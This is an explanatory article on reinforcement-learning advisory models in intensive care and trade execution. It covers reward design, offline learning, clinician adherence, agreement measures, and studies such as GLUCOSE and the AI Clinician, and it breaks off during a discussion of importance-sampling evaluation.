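# Reinforcement-learning decision support in healthcare and finance: professional judgement, over-reliance and assurance before use

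## What does an advisory model learn, and what does the human in the loop do?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions, taken in sequence, bring the highest total reward. It became known for its success in board and video games, where a program can lose a million rounds without harming anyone. Researchers have since applied it to medicine and finance, where decisions also come in sequence and early choices limit later ones. Some of that work has produced advisory models, which learn to suggest an action, such as a drug dose, a trade or a loan decision, and leave a professional to carry it out, change it or refuse it.

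An advisory model proposes what to do next, based on an estimate of everything that will follow, whereas a risk score only estimates how likely a patient is to die or a borrower to default. Whether the patient or client ends up safer depends as much on what the professional does with the proposal as on how good the model's estimate is.

### A treatment and a trade in the same vocabulary

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. When a patient in intensive care has sepsis, the team decides every few hours how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid can fill the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off circulation to the fingers or gut.

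The *state* is the description of the patient at the moment of decision. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) include fixed traits, such as age and existing illness, and changing measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results. One study in their review, on blood sugar in sepsis, compressed 128 variables to 32 so that the model could learn from a limited number of records. The state never describes the patient completely. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that health records are partial observations shaped by clinicians' own behaviour, and that an entry may show that a drug was ordered rather than that it was given.

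The *action* is the treatment for the next interval. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which concerns low blood pressure during surgery, sorts fluid and vasopressor doses into bins and treats each pair of bins as one action, with a new choice every 15 minutes. Five bins for each would give 25 possible actions. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports that sepsis researchers usually work in four-hour steps. A clinician, however, may act within minutes of a deterioration and then change nothing for half a day.

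The *reward* is the number that the algorithm is designed to maximise, as a stand-in for the outcome people want. In the blood-sugar study, the model received +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. Another study in the same review, on when to take patients off a ventilator, scored each step instead, with a penalty for every further hour on the machine and a bonus if vital signs stayed steady after its removal. Both rewards are incomplete measures of the patient's welfare. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) lists tolerability, cost and quality of life among the things that a survival reward leaves out.

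A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol but note that it can use far more detail about the individual patient. A policy may be a table with a row for each state, or a neural network that takes the state as input and returns a preferred dose.

The same terms apply to a trader who must sell a large block of shares by the close of the day. Selling everything at once uses up the best offers and pushes the price down, while selling slowly exposes the unsold shares to market movements. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), the seller starts with a fixed number of lots, acts at evenly spaced moments and must hold nothing at the end. The state has to contain at least the time and the unsold inventory. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning*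 (2024) adds the best prices on either side and the imbalance between buyers and sellers in the limit order book, which is the list of offers waiting at each price. In the simplest models, such as *Double Deep Q-Learning for Optimal Execution* (2018), the action is the number of shares to sell immediately. Richer models also allow placing or cancelling orders that wait for a better price.

The reward for such a trade typically compares the price obtained with the price at the start, then subtracts a charge for using up orders in the book and a penalty for any shares outstanding at the deadline. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) gives a more general formula, a weighted sum that adds return and compliance with the rules and subtracts risk and cost. Somebody has to choose the weights. Zhao makes the same point about medicine and concludes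 that designers should not express an absolute clinical prohibition only as a large negative reward, because an optimiser can accept a large penalty in exchange for a larger gain.

*Discounting* settles how much later rewards count now. The algorithm maximises not the next reward but the discounted total

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that survival brings a reward of 100, and that it arrives 18 steps after the next reward, which is three days at four-hour steps. With γ at 0.99 it counts for about 83 today; with γ at 0.9, for about 15. In the second case a reward of 20 for better blood pressure at the very next step would outweigh survival. A share sale that ends the same day is less sensitive to γ, since the deadline already limits how far ahead the model has to reckon.

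Many of these models learn by estimating an action value, Q(s, a): the discounted total to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best available actions from then on. For each step in the data the algorithm adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the algorithm closes. Once the estimates settle, the model suggests the action with the highest Q. Because it uses the maximum, the formula scores the noon dose as if the model will also choose every later dose. If a physician accepts the suggestion at noon but overrides the one at four o'clock, the noon score does not describe the treatment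 the patient receives.

### Learning without experiments on patients

A program can learn a game by trying different actions, including bad ones, and seeing which work. Hospitals cannot allow this kind of exploration outside a formal trial because it would expose patients to what Frost and colleagues describe as unjustifiable risks. Medical researchers therefore rely mostly on offline RL, which learns only from past records. Those records show what happened under the behaviour policy, which is how clinicians actually treated patients, and the algorithm has to infer what would have happened under a different policy. The AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis model, learned its fluid and vasopressor doses this way.

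There are exceptions at both ends of the risk scale. Zhao notes that a phone app can randomise low-risk messages to patients and learn from the responses as it runs. For type 1 diabetes, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts a simulator in place of animal studies. Frost and colleagues used its virtual patients to test insulin policies that no ethics committee would have allowed on real ones.

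Exploration in finance costs money rather than health, but Hoque and colleagues judge that the cost can still be prohibitive. Developers can instead train a policy on historical data, which they can also use to backtest the finished policy, or in a simulator. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, observes that RL researchers have traditionally controlled the process that generates their data and could produce millions of trial runs at almost no cost. A simulator gives developers in finance that control and supply of trial runs. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) and *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) both train trading policies in artificial order books. Recorded prices don't reflect the effect of a block sale that never took place, whereas a simulator can try to reproduce how other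 traders would react to it. The reliability of its results depends on how accurately it imitates those traders.

### Two kinds of human in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers two different jobs. In the first, people shape the model during training. They may compare pairs of outputs and say which is better, so that a program can turn their preferences into a reward. This is RL from human feedback, the technique developers use to tune chatbots. Rawat classes it as a use of RL at training time and warns against counting it as evidence that RL can control a live system. "Expert feedback" is a better name for this job, because the experts may no longer be involved by the time anyone uses the model.

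The other job belongs to the professional who sees a suggestion about a particular patient or client and makes the final decision. Hospitals and banks mean this human in the loop when they offer human oversight as a safeguard. The two jobs protect against different failures. Expert feedback can improve the reward and therefore the suggestions overall, but it cannot catch a wrong dose for a particular patient as a physician at the bedside can. That physician, however, usually has no say in what the model was rewarded for.

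How much the professional decides depends on how much authority the institution gives the software. CURATE.AI, a dosing tool for high blood pressure and diabetes that its developers do not describe as RL, had a purely advisory role in the pilot reported in *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*. The physician received a recommended dose at each monthly visit and decided what to prescribe, and the research team recorded whether the prescription matched the recommendation.

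Much trading software has more authority than that. BestEx Research (2026) sells trade-execution algorithms, which it does not present as RL, and advertises more than 150 settings that let a trading desk control urgency, volume limits and the like. The algorithm places orders by itself within those settings, while a trader watches and steps in when an alert appears. The product tracks thousands of live orders at once, so nobody could approve them one by one. The professional here sets limits and supervises instead of judging suggestions.

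At the most automated end of the range, the software acts alone. *Wheels in motion* (Parsons, 2026) reports that the fund manager AllianceBernstein has fully automated the execution of its currency trades, again without any indication that RL is involved. In medicine, Zhao finds that some RL studies only generate hypotheses, some support a clinician and some control a device, and argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require stronger evidence. An algorithm's authority depends on how it is installed, since a hospital could connect the same insulin policy to a screen that a clinician reads or to a pump that delivers the dose.

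### What reaches the patient or client

An advisory model changes care only through clinicians' responses to it. They may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, and Zhao calls the result a joint human–AI policy. This policy is the care actually delivered, and it depends on the model, the clinician and the interface, including when the suggestion appears, whether it shows one dose or a range, and how many clicks it takes to refuse. Evaluating the model alone therefore does not evaluate the care patients will receive.

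In its simplest form the joint policy is a mixture. If a professional follows the suggestion with probability θ and otherwise does what she would have done anyway, then

joint policy = θ × model's policy + (1 − θ) × professional's own policy.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) examines this kind of partial adherence. A model often should not recommend the policy that would be best if everyone obeyed it. In an invented example, usual sepsis care scores 70, and a two-step plan to hold back fluid now and start the vasopressor early at the next step scores 100 if the physician does both. The plan scores 0 if she holds back the fluid and then declines the drug. If she refuses the first step, she continues with usual care. If she follows each suggestion six times in ten, the full plan happens 36% of the time, the dangerous half-plan 24% and usual care 40%. The average score is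 36 + 0 + 28 = 64, which is worse than usual care alone. The paper's simulations also produced severe losses when the designer ignored partial adherence. The size of those losses varied with the professional's habits and how often she followed the advice.

One response is to build the human reaction into the model. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) estimates how often the person follows advice and adjusts the recommendations to match. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, add an option to withhold advice, so that the machine gives it only at important moments. Both are mathematical models of advice-taking, not observations of professionals at work. A single adherence rate also doesn't show which suggestions people refuse, which is the most useful thing to know. A physician who refuses four in ten suggestions at random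 makes a good model less useful, but if the four she refuses are exactly the bad ones, she and the model together do better than either would alone.

Three terms describe how this can go wrong. *Over-reliance* means following a suggestion that is worse than one's own judgement. *Under-reliance* means rejecting a suggestion that is better than one's own judgement. Both depend on comparing the option the professional chose with the one she did not, so an acceptance rate cannot measure either. A 90% acceptance rate is excellent if the suggestions are nearly always better than her own judgement and alarming if they are not. A bad outcome is not proof of either, because a sound dose sometimes fails. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated suggestion replace one's own search and checking. It describes how a person reached a decision, whereas over-reliance describes whether following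 the advice made that decision worse. A trader who accepts a suggested order without looking at the market shows automation bias even if the order is right, and a trader who checks everything can still convince himself to accept a bad one.

### How much of this is in use

In medicine, RL advice is still mostly at the research stage. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found that three had tested a model in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 had relied on historical data alone. The insulin-dosing model in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* is one of the systems that have reached patients. It was tested in a small feasibility trial in hospital, and its developers propose it as an aid for junior physicians and non-specialists. *Machine learning and AI for cancer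 research and care*, a review from August 2026, describes RL as less mature in cancer care than other kinds of machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, from May 2026, still treats prospective validation as a requirement for deployment.

The use of RL in finance is harder to assess because firms keep their strategies and results private, so Hoque and colleagues had to base their review of 167 articles on public studies. Rawat finds documented field uses of RL rare across the economy. His cases come from areas such as recommendations, advertising auctions, inventory and building control, but he leaves trade execution and portfolio management to other surveys, so their absence from his list is weak evidence that RL is rarely used for them. The public tools are geared more to research than to practice. *FinRL-X* (2026) describes the best-known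 open platforms as concentrating on training environments rather than live deployment. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they were talking about AI agents in general. Trading desks may well use RL advice privately more than the literature suggests, but these reviews give no public count.

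## How is a model trained to agree with professionals, and what does agreement prove?

Developers can make an advisory model resemble professionals by training it to copy their recorded decisions, penalising it for departing from those decisions, deriving its reward from experts' judgements, or adjusting its suggestions to the person using it. These methods differ in whom the model agrees with and in whether training uses patients' or clients' outcomes.

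### Copying recorded decisions

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. It treats past decisions as the right answers and trains a model to predict the action from the state. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the cloned policy as the one that makes the recorded actions most likely:

cloned policy = the π that maximises the average of log π(a | s)

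where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the average runs over all the recorded pairs of state and action. Suppose the records contain 100 patients in nearly the same state, and clinicians gave treatment A to 80 of them and B to 20. If the policy chooses A with probability p, training maximises 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.8. The clone reproduces the split. It does so even if the two groups came from two hospitals with opposite rules, in which case it blends them into a policy that neither hospital follows.

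The formula does not include outcomes, so the clone would still favour A even if every patient on A had died and every patient on B had recovered. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) objects to imitation on these grounds, because it reproduces practice rather than improving on it. A copy of good specialists could still help a junior physician on a night shift, so a clone's value depends heavily on whose decisions are in the records.

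Suppose 100 patients have the same description in the data, and clinicians chose option A for 80 of them and option B for the other 20. An advisory model usually displays one suggestion, not a set of probabilities. If it always shows the most common choice, it suggests A for all 100 patients and matches the clinicians 80 times. A model that drew each suggestion at random from the same 80/20 split would match them only 68 times on average (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). No model given the same description can expect more than 80 matches, so 80% agreement is the best achievable score for this decision. It would be a poor score for a decision on which clinicians nearly always agree.

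### Letting outcomes pull the model away from practice

Offline RL uses outcomes to estimate the action value Q, and an unconstrained algorithm suggests the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are least reliable for actions that clinicians rarely took, and the algorithm tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) studied children whose blood is oxygenated by a machine outside the body because their heart or lungs have failed. They warn that an unprecedented change to the machine's oxygen or gas flow may be clinically unacceptable, however high its estimated value.

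A common remedy is to charge the model for leaving the behaviour policy. For a single decision, the algorithm maximises

(average Q under π) − α × KL(π ‖ π_b)

where π is the new policy and π_b the behaviour policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and equals zero when they are identical. The number α sets the price of departing from practice. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so Q − α log(π/π_b) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives the solution that *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives:

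π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α) ÷ Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy starts from what clinicians did and multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value.

The same clinicians chose A 80% of the time and B 20%. If Q is 0 for A and 1 for B, then with α at 4 the factor for B is exp(0.25), about 1.28, which raises B's weight from 0.20 to 0.257. A's weight stays at 0.80, so B's probability is about 24% after dividing by the sum. With α at 1, B's probability is 40%, and with α at 0.25 it is 93%. B becomes the more likely choice once α falls below about 0.72. The records and the estimated benefit are the same throughout, so the developer's choice of α determines whether the physician sees A or B.

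According to *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage* (2023), the model returns to the behaviour policy as α grows without limit, and the constraint disappears at α = 0. The formula has the same form for a sequence of decisions, but Q must also include later penalties. If clinicians never took an action, its recorded probability is zero, and at any α above zero the formula only multiplies that probability by a factor, so it stays zero. The method therefore cannot propose a treatment that nobody in the records tried, although it can make a minority practice the standard suggestion.

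Batch-constrained Q-learning draws the boundary differently. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) uses it for the first stage of its system. The algorithm keeps only the actions that clinicians were likely enough to take and picks the one with the highest Q. In the example, it would always suggest B with a threshold of 10% and A with a threshold of 30%.

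Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues count cases instead. Their algorithm groups similar states and uses its estimate for an action only if clinicians took that action at least 5, 10 or 15 times in the group. Two patients out of 10 and 200 out of 1,000 are both 20%, but only the second gives much evidence about the action. If an action falls below the minimum, the model recommends it as often as clinicians took it. Conservative Q-learning, another widely used method, lowers the estimated values of actions that rarely appear in the records.

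### Learning a reward from comparisons

All of these algorithms need a reward. An expert who cannot put a number on a good recovery may still be able to say which of two patients recovered better. Preference learning turns such comparisons into a reward, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(R(i)) ÷ [exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))]

Here i and j are two options, such as two courses of treatment, and R is the total reward that the model assigns to each. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts R to make the preferences that people expressed as likely as possible. An RL algorithm then searches for a policy that earns a high R, so any bias in those preferences becomes part of what the policy is optimised for.

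In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) derived comparisons from discharge summaries instead of asking clinicians to make them. A language model read the summaries, in which clinicians describe a finished hospital stay, and scored each patient's course from 1 (a rapid death that treatment might have averted) to 5 (a good recovery). In each pair, the course with the higher score counted as the preferred one. Pairs with a wider gap in score carried more weight, as did summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. The final data covered 25,370 intensive care stays.

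Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Their agreement with the language model was 0.910, against 0.917 among themselves, on a weighted kappa where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The language model evidently scored the summaries much as clinicians do. This agreement doesn't show whether the treatment caused a high score, since a patient may score 5 because she arrived less ill. Nobody compared two doses, either. The preferences concern how whole stays turned out, so the algorithm has to infer which doses helped.

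Tan and colleagues then used conservative Q-learning to train a policy for fluids and vasopressors on the learned reward, and examined whether patients did better when their clinicians' doses were closer to the policy's. The association with deaths in hospital was about as strong as for a policy trained on survival alone, while the associations with days free of organ support and time to recovery from shock were stronger. The pattern was weaker but still present among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations, not causal effects.

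The finding that clinicians who departed from the policy also gave more treatment is weaker than it looks. The policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so almost any departure from it for those patients means giving more.

### Adjusting to one clinician during use

A model can also keep learning from its user after installation. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends ventilator settings. Several language-model components, rather than an RL policy, produce its suggestions, which then go through fixed safety checks. The part that learns is a contextual bandit, a simpler relative of RL that learns which option suits the present situation without planning a sequence of actions.

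The bandit has twelve options, each representing a preference a clinician might have, such as taking small cautious steps, moving boldly towards a target, or giving priority to oxygen levels, lung protection or the patient's comfort. In each cycle the system proposes settings and the clinician accepts or rejects them. If the clinician rejects them, the system uses the clinician's reason to revise only the part of the plan at fault. Once the clinician accepts a proposal, the bandit updates that clinician's profile, which helps to rank the next suggestions.

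Li and colleagues tested the system on past records containing 7,447 ventilator settings, and had experts rate 100 cycles. The mean squared error in predicting the next recorded setting was 0.102 with the preference profile and 0.128 without it. The overall rating was 4.11 out of 5 with the profile and 3.89 without. The number of rejected proposals per cycle also tended to fall over 100 cycles with a single clinician. The paper calls this number "regret", which in bandit research normally means the reward lost by not making the best choice. Here it doesn't include patient outcomes, so a clinician who immediately accepted a harmful setting would produce a regret of zero. The number may also have fallen partly because the clinician got used to the system.

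These measures all record resemblance or approval. They support the claim that the profile makes suggestions more acceptable, which could save time at the bedside. But the bandit receives the same signal from a clinician who is rightly cautious and from one who is too slow to reduce ventilator support, and it will adapt to both. The safety checks stop only settings that break a fixed rule.

Expert feedback during use can focus on uncertain decisions instead of matters of style. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests expert input only when its five internal models disagree strongly, which happened in 13.1% of simulated cases and 39.9% of cases from an ovarian cancer dataset. In the experiments, however, a trained outcome model stood in for the expert, so the results don't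 show how good real physicians' answers would be or what the system would learn from them.

### Whose preferences count in finance

The case for learning preferences is stronger in finance, because the right portfolio depends on how much risk the client is willing to bear. *Robo-advising* (2019) aims to learn this risk tolerance from investors' portfolio choices. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) comes closer to learning from professionals, because it uses mutual funds' holdings. Its method is inverse optimisation rather than RL. It assumes that each fund balances expected return against variance, and infers the level of risk aversion that would make the observed holdings the best choice.

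A simple case shows the reasoning and its weak point. With one risky asset, the standard formula for the best share of wealth to invest is

share = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points more than cash, with a variance of 0.04. An investor who puts half her money in shares then has a risk aversion of 2.5, and one who puts in a quarter appears to have a risk aversion of 5. But if the second investor expects shares to beat cash by only 2.5 points, her risk aversion is also 2.5, and the two investors differ only in their forecasts. A model that uses only data on holdings can misclassify a pessimistic forecast, or neglect of the account, as a preference.

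In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) try to separate the two by having a robo-adviser, software that recommends investments, tell the client its view of the market before proposing an investment. The client scores the proposal before knowing how it will turn out, and indicates whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. The software uses this feedback to update its estimate of her risk aversion, then tries again. Wang and Wong prove that the chance of an acceptable recommendation approaches 1 as the exchanges continue, even if the scores contain errors, under a particular model of preferences in which aversion to risking a given sum does not change with wealth. The proof covers clients who behave as the model assumes, and it takes the market forecast as given.

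A client's agreement carries some weight on how much risk she wants, because only she can decide that, but much less on whether a forecast is right or a product is overpriced. Most medical dosing decisions are more like judging a forecast than choosing how much risk to take. Patients differ in what they value, but the physician's preferences don't affect whether a dose of insulin will cause dangerously low blood sugar.

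### GLUCOSE, and agreement with whom

GLUCOSE is an offline RL model that suggests hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained it on 5,228 patients with a form of conservative Q-learning that estimates the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. They trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of performance on their internal test patients. Choosing the version this way makes the internal results look somewhat better than they should, so the 649 patients from a separate database of 208 US hospitals provide a better check.

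GLUCOSE had a smaller average dosing error than the treating clinicians, at 0.9 units against 1.97 in the internal data and 1.90 against 2.24 in the external data. The error is the absolute distance from a reference dose, which is the mean of the hourly doses that two senior endocrinologists recommended for 20 patients, ten from each dataset. The endocrinologists saw each patient's whole first day, including the insulin that clinicians had given and the blood sugar that followed. The figures therefore show that GLUCOSE came closer to two specialists' retrospective opinion than the treating clinicians did. They do not measure distance from a dose known to be correct, or any effect on patients.

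The endocrinologists' doses are a demanding standard because they were chosen with hindsight, which neither GLUCOSE nor the treating clinicians had. The endocrinologists also saw the doses already given, which may have drawn their own choices closer to those doses and so favoured the clinicians. However, the comparison included only twenty patients, and hourly doses for the same patient are not independent observations.

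Six other clinicians dosed the same patients with the same hindsight. In the internal data, senior intensive-care physicians came within 0.82 units of the reference, juniors within 1.15 and nurse practitioners within 1.23. None of these differed significantly from GLUCOSE, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Two other senior physicians, who did not know which doses came from the model, rated GLUCOSE as good as or better than the human dosing schemes for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

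GLUCOSE's suggested dose exactly matched the dose given by treating clinicians only 27.3% of the time in the internal data and 20.3% in the external data. A developer who had required close agreement with those clinicians would have rejected a model supported by the judgement of two specialists.

The sharpest disagreements came at a blood sugar of about 140 mg/dL, where clinicians gave 5.9 units of insulin on average and the model suggested 1.8. The reward may explain some of this gap. Desman and colleagues count anything from 70 to 180 as good control, but their reward is highest between 140 and 180 and falls to about −0.31 at 110. A clinician aiming for the middle of the wider range would give more insulin than a model trained on the narrower one.

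### Does agreement mean safety?

Researchers measure agreement in ways that can give different results. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) uses a concordance rate, the share of visits at which the model's recommendation matches the care given. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) scores how close the proposed doses are to the recorded ones, so a near miss counts for almost as much as a match. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses the probability that the model would have assigned to the clinician's action, and treats a low value as a sign that the action was poor by the policy's criteria. Used this way, the measure evaluates the clinician's action, whereas the concordance rate is usually used to evaluate the model.

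Comparing a model's suggestions with practice catches those that no competent professional would consider. In the study of children on life support, limiting the algorithm to well-recorded actions cut its disagreement with clinicians by 71% compared with the unconstrained version. Large departures from practice are also a sensible place to start an expert review. But an average can hide a serious departure. A model that matches the clinician for 23 hours and then suggests ten times the right dose of insulin has a concordance of 96% for the day. A fixed limit, such as the cap of 10 units an hour that Desman and colleagues place on GLUCOSE, guards against that error directly.

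Beyond this basic screening, agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the professional and the model could have erred separately. Suppose a physician and a model each choose correctly between two treatments 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right in almost 99% of the cases where they agree, because a shared answer is wrong only when both err. If the model copies the physician perfectly, they always agree but are still right only 90% of the time. Training a model to agree with the physician increases agreement by removing the independence that would make it informative. It can also make the physician more confident without making her more accurate.

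A model that copies professionals also copies their errors. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives the example of physicians who prescribe unnecessary antibiotics because patients press for them. A clone would learn to do the same for similar patients. Tan and colleagues point out that methods that infer a reward from clinicians' behaviour usually assume the behaviour was close to optimal, and that this is often untrue because expertise and hospital protocols vary.

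Local habits are harder to identify. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) grouped test patients by the oncologist who had written their treatment plan, and the trained model's scores differed across the three groups (p = 0.014). The oncologists also treated different mixes of patients, so this is only weak evidence that a model fits one physician's style better than another's. The training method provides a stronger argument, since a model trained in one hospital cannot distinguish between a rule that protects patients and a local custom.

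Concordance also can't show which choice is better when professionals disagree. If half of them choose treatment A and half choose B, a model that always suggests A and one that always suggests B both score 50%, even if one treatment is much better. Nor can agreement rates distinguish a harmless split from a dangerous one. Some splits are harmless, which is why Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, train models to offer a set of near-equivalent actions.

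The more closely a model matches a professional's decisions, the less it can improve them. A suggestion that repeats what she was about to do may reassure her or save time, but it doesn't change the treatment. Any gain in outcomes for an expert user must come from cases where she disagrees with the model and changes her mind for the better. A less experienced user has more to gain from a model of expert practice because his choices differ from it more often.

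Developers sometimes also argue that patients did better when their clinicians happened to do what the model would have suggested. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* explains why this proves little. In sepsis, clinicians give the largest doses to the sickest patients. If their doses are compared with a policy of giving nothing, the largest differences will be in the patients most likely to die. Mortality will therefore rise as doses move further from that policy, even though nobody would defend it. The comparison is confounded by severity of illness, which increases both the dose and the risk of death.

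*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) found that restricting a comparison to patients whose entire treatment matched the policy left only a few patients, most of whom had unusually short stays in intensive care.

Developers who keep a model close to practice have a good reply to much of this, and it doesn't assume that clinicians are right. Records can support an estimate only for treatments that clinicians gave. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy from acting where the algorithm would have to extrapolate. A modest improvement supported by evidence may well be a better basis for a trial than a large one that exists only in the model's estimates.

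The reply justifies caution about unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy close to professional practice is safe. *BRAC+* (2021) shows mathematically that the Q values of the new policy and the behaviour policy can differ by any amount even when the KL divergence between them is small. Raising the use of B from 20% to 24% is a small change in probability, but it matters a great deal if B is sometimes fatal. The records are also least helpful when professionals all agree. If every clinician gives A, there are no patients on B to compare, so a shared mistake will look like settled practice.

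In the study of children on life support, the constrained policy had an estimated value 1.28 points higher than imitation on the reward scale, and it stayed much closer to clinicians' decisions than unconstrained RL did. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues also report a 38% better "balance score" than unconstrained RL, but that score combines estimated value with closeness to clinicians, so a better score is an improvement only if closeness is worth having. They estimated the value from the existing records of 78 children, a method called off-policy evaluation.

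## Can patient records show that a treatment policy is safer than clinicians' own decisions?

The best-known attempt to prove a policy's value from records alone is the AI Clinician, a sepsis model that learned fluid and vasopressor doses from past admissions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) evaluated it on patient records, without treating anyone on its advice. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they claimed that the model's treatments had a higher estimated value than clinicians' own, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians happened to give the doses it would have suggested.

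### Building the AI Clinician

The developers built the model from a random 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital. They described each patient by 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses, in four-hour steps over at most 72 hours. A clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 750 states, and the model treated patients in the same state as interchangeable.

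Each of the two treatments had five dose bins, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses that clinicians had given, which made 25 possible actions. The suggested dose was the median of the chosen bin. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor of 0.99.

The developers then counted how often patients in a given state who received a given action moved to each of the other states, and used these frequencies as a crude simulator of intensive care. They left out transitions seen fewer than five times so that the model could not suggest a treatment clinicians had hardly ever tried. An algorithm called policy iteration started from a random policy, estimated its value in every state, switched each state to the action with the highest estimated value, and repeated these steps until the policy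 stopped changing. The resulting policy is the best one for the simulator, but it is the best for patients only if the simulator is right about what would have happened to them under other treatment.

The developers excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn as futile, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. The rule covered patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of data collection and died within 24 hours. The reason is sound, but the rule could also exclude a patient whose team stopped the drug too early, and whose death would have been evidence against stopping.

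The developers built 500 versions of the model from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of value on the remaining 20% of the Boston data. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units. On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the model's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. The model's policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians did, and would have had patients on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of the actual 17%.

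### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

These values came from importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation. It gives more weight to records in which clinicians happened to act as the new policy would, to make up for their rarity. The weight of one patient's record is a product with one ratio for each decision:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) ÷ π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) ÷ π_b(a_T | s_T)]

where π is the new policy, π_b the behaviour policy and T the number of decisions. If the new policy is twice as likely as clinicians to take the recorded action, that step doubles the weight. If it would never take that action, the weight of the whole record falls to zero. With G for a patient's discounted total reward and N for the number of patients, there are two common ways to average:

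basic estimate = (w₁G₁ + … + w_N G_N) ÷ N

weighted estimate = (w₁G₁ + … + w_N G_N) ÷ (w₁ + … + w_N)

The basic estimate is right on average but can vary widely from sample to sample. The AI Clinician's developers used the weighted estimate, which is somewhat biased but varies less.

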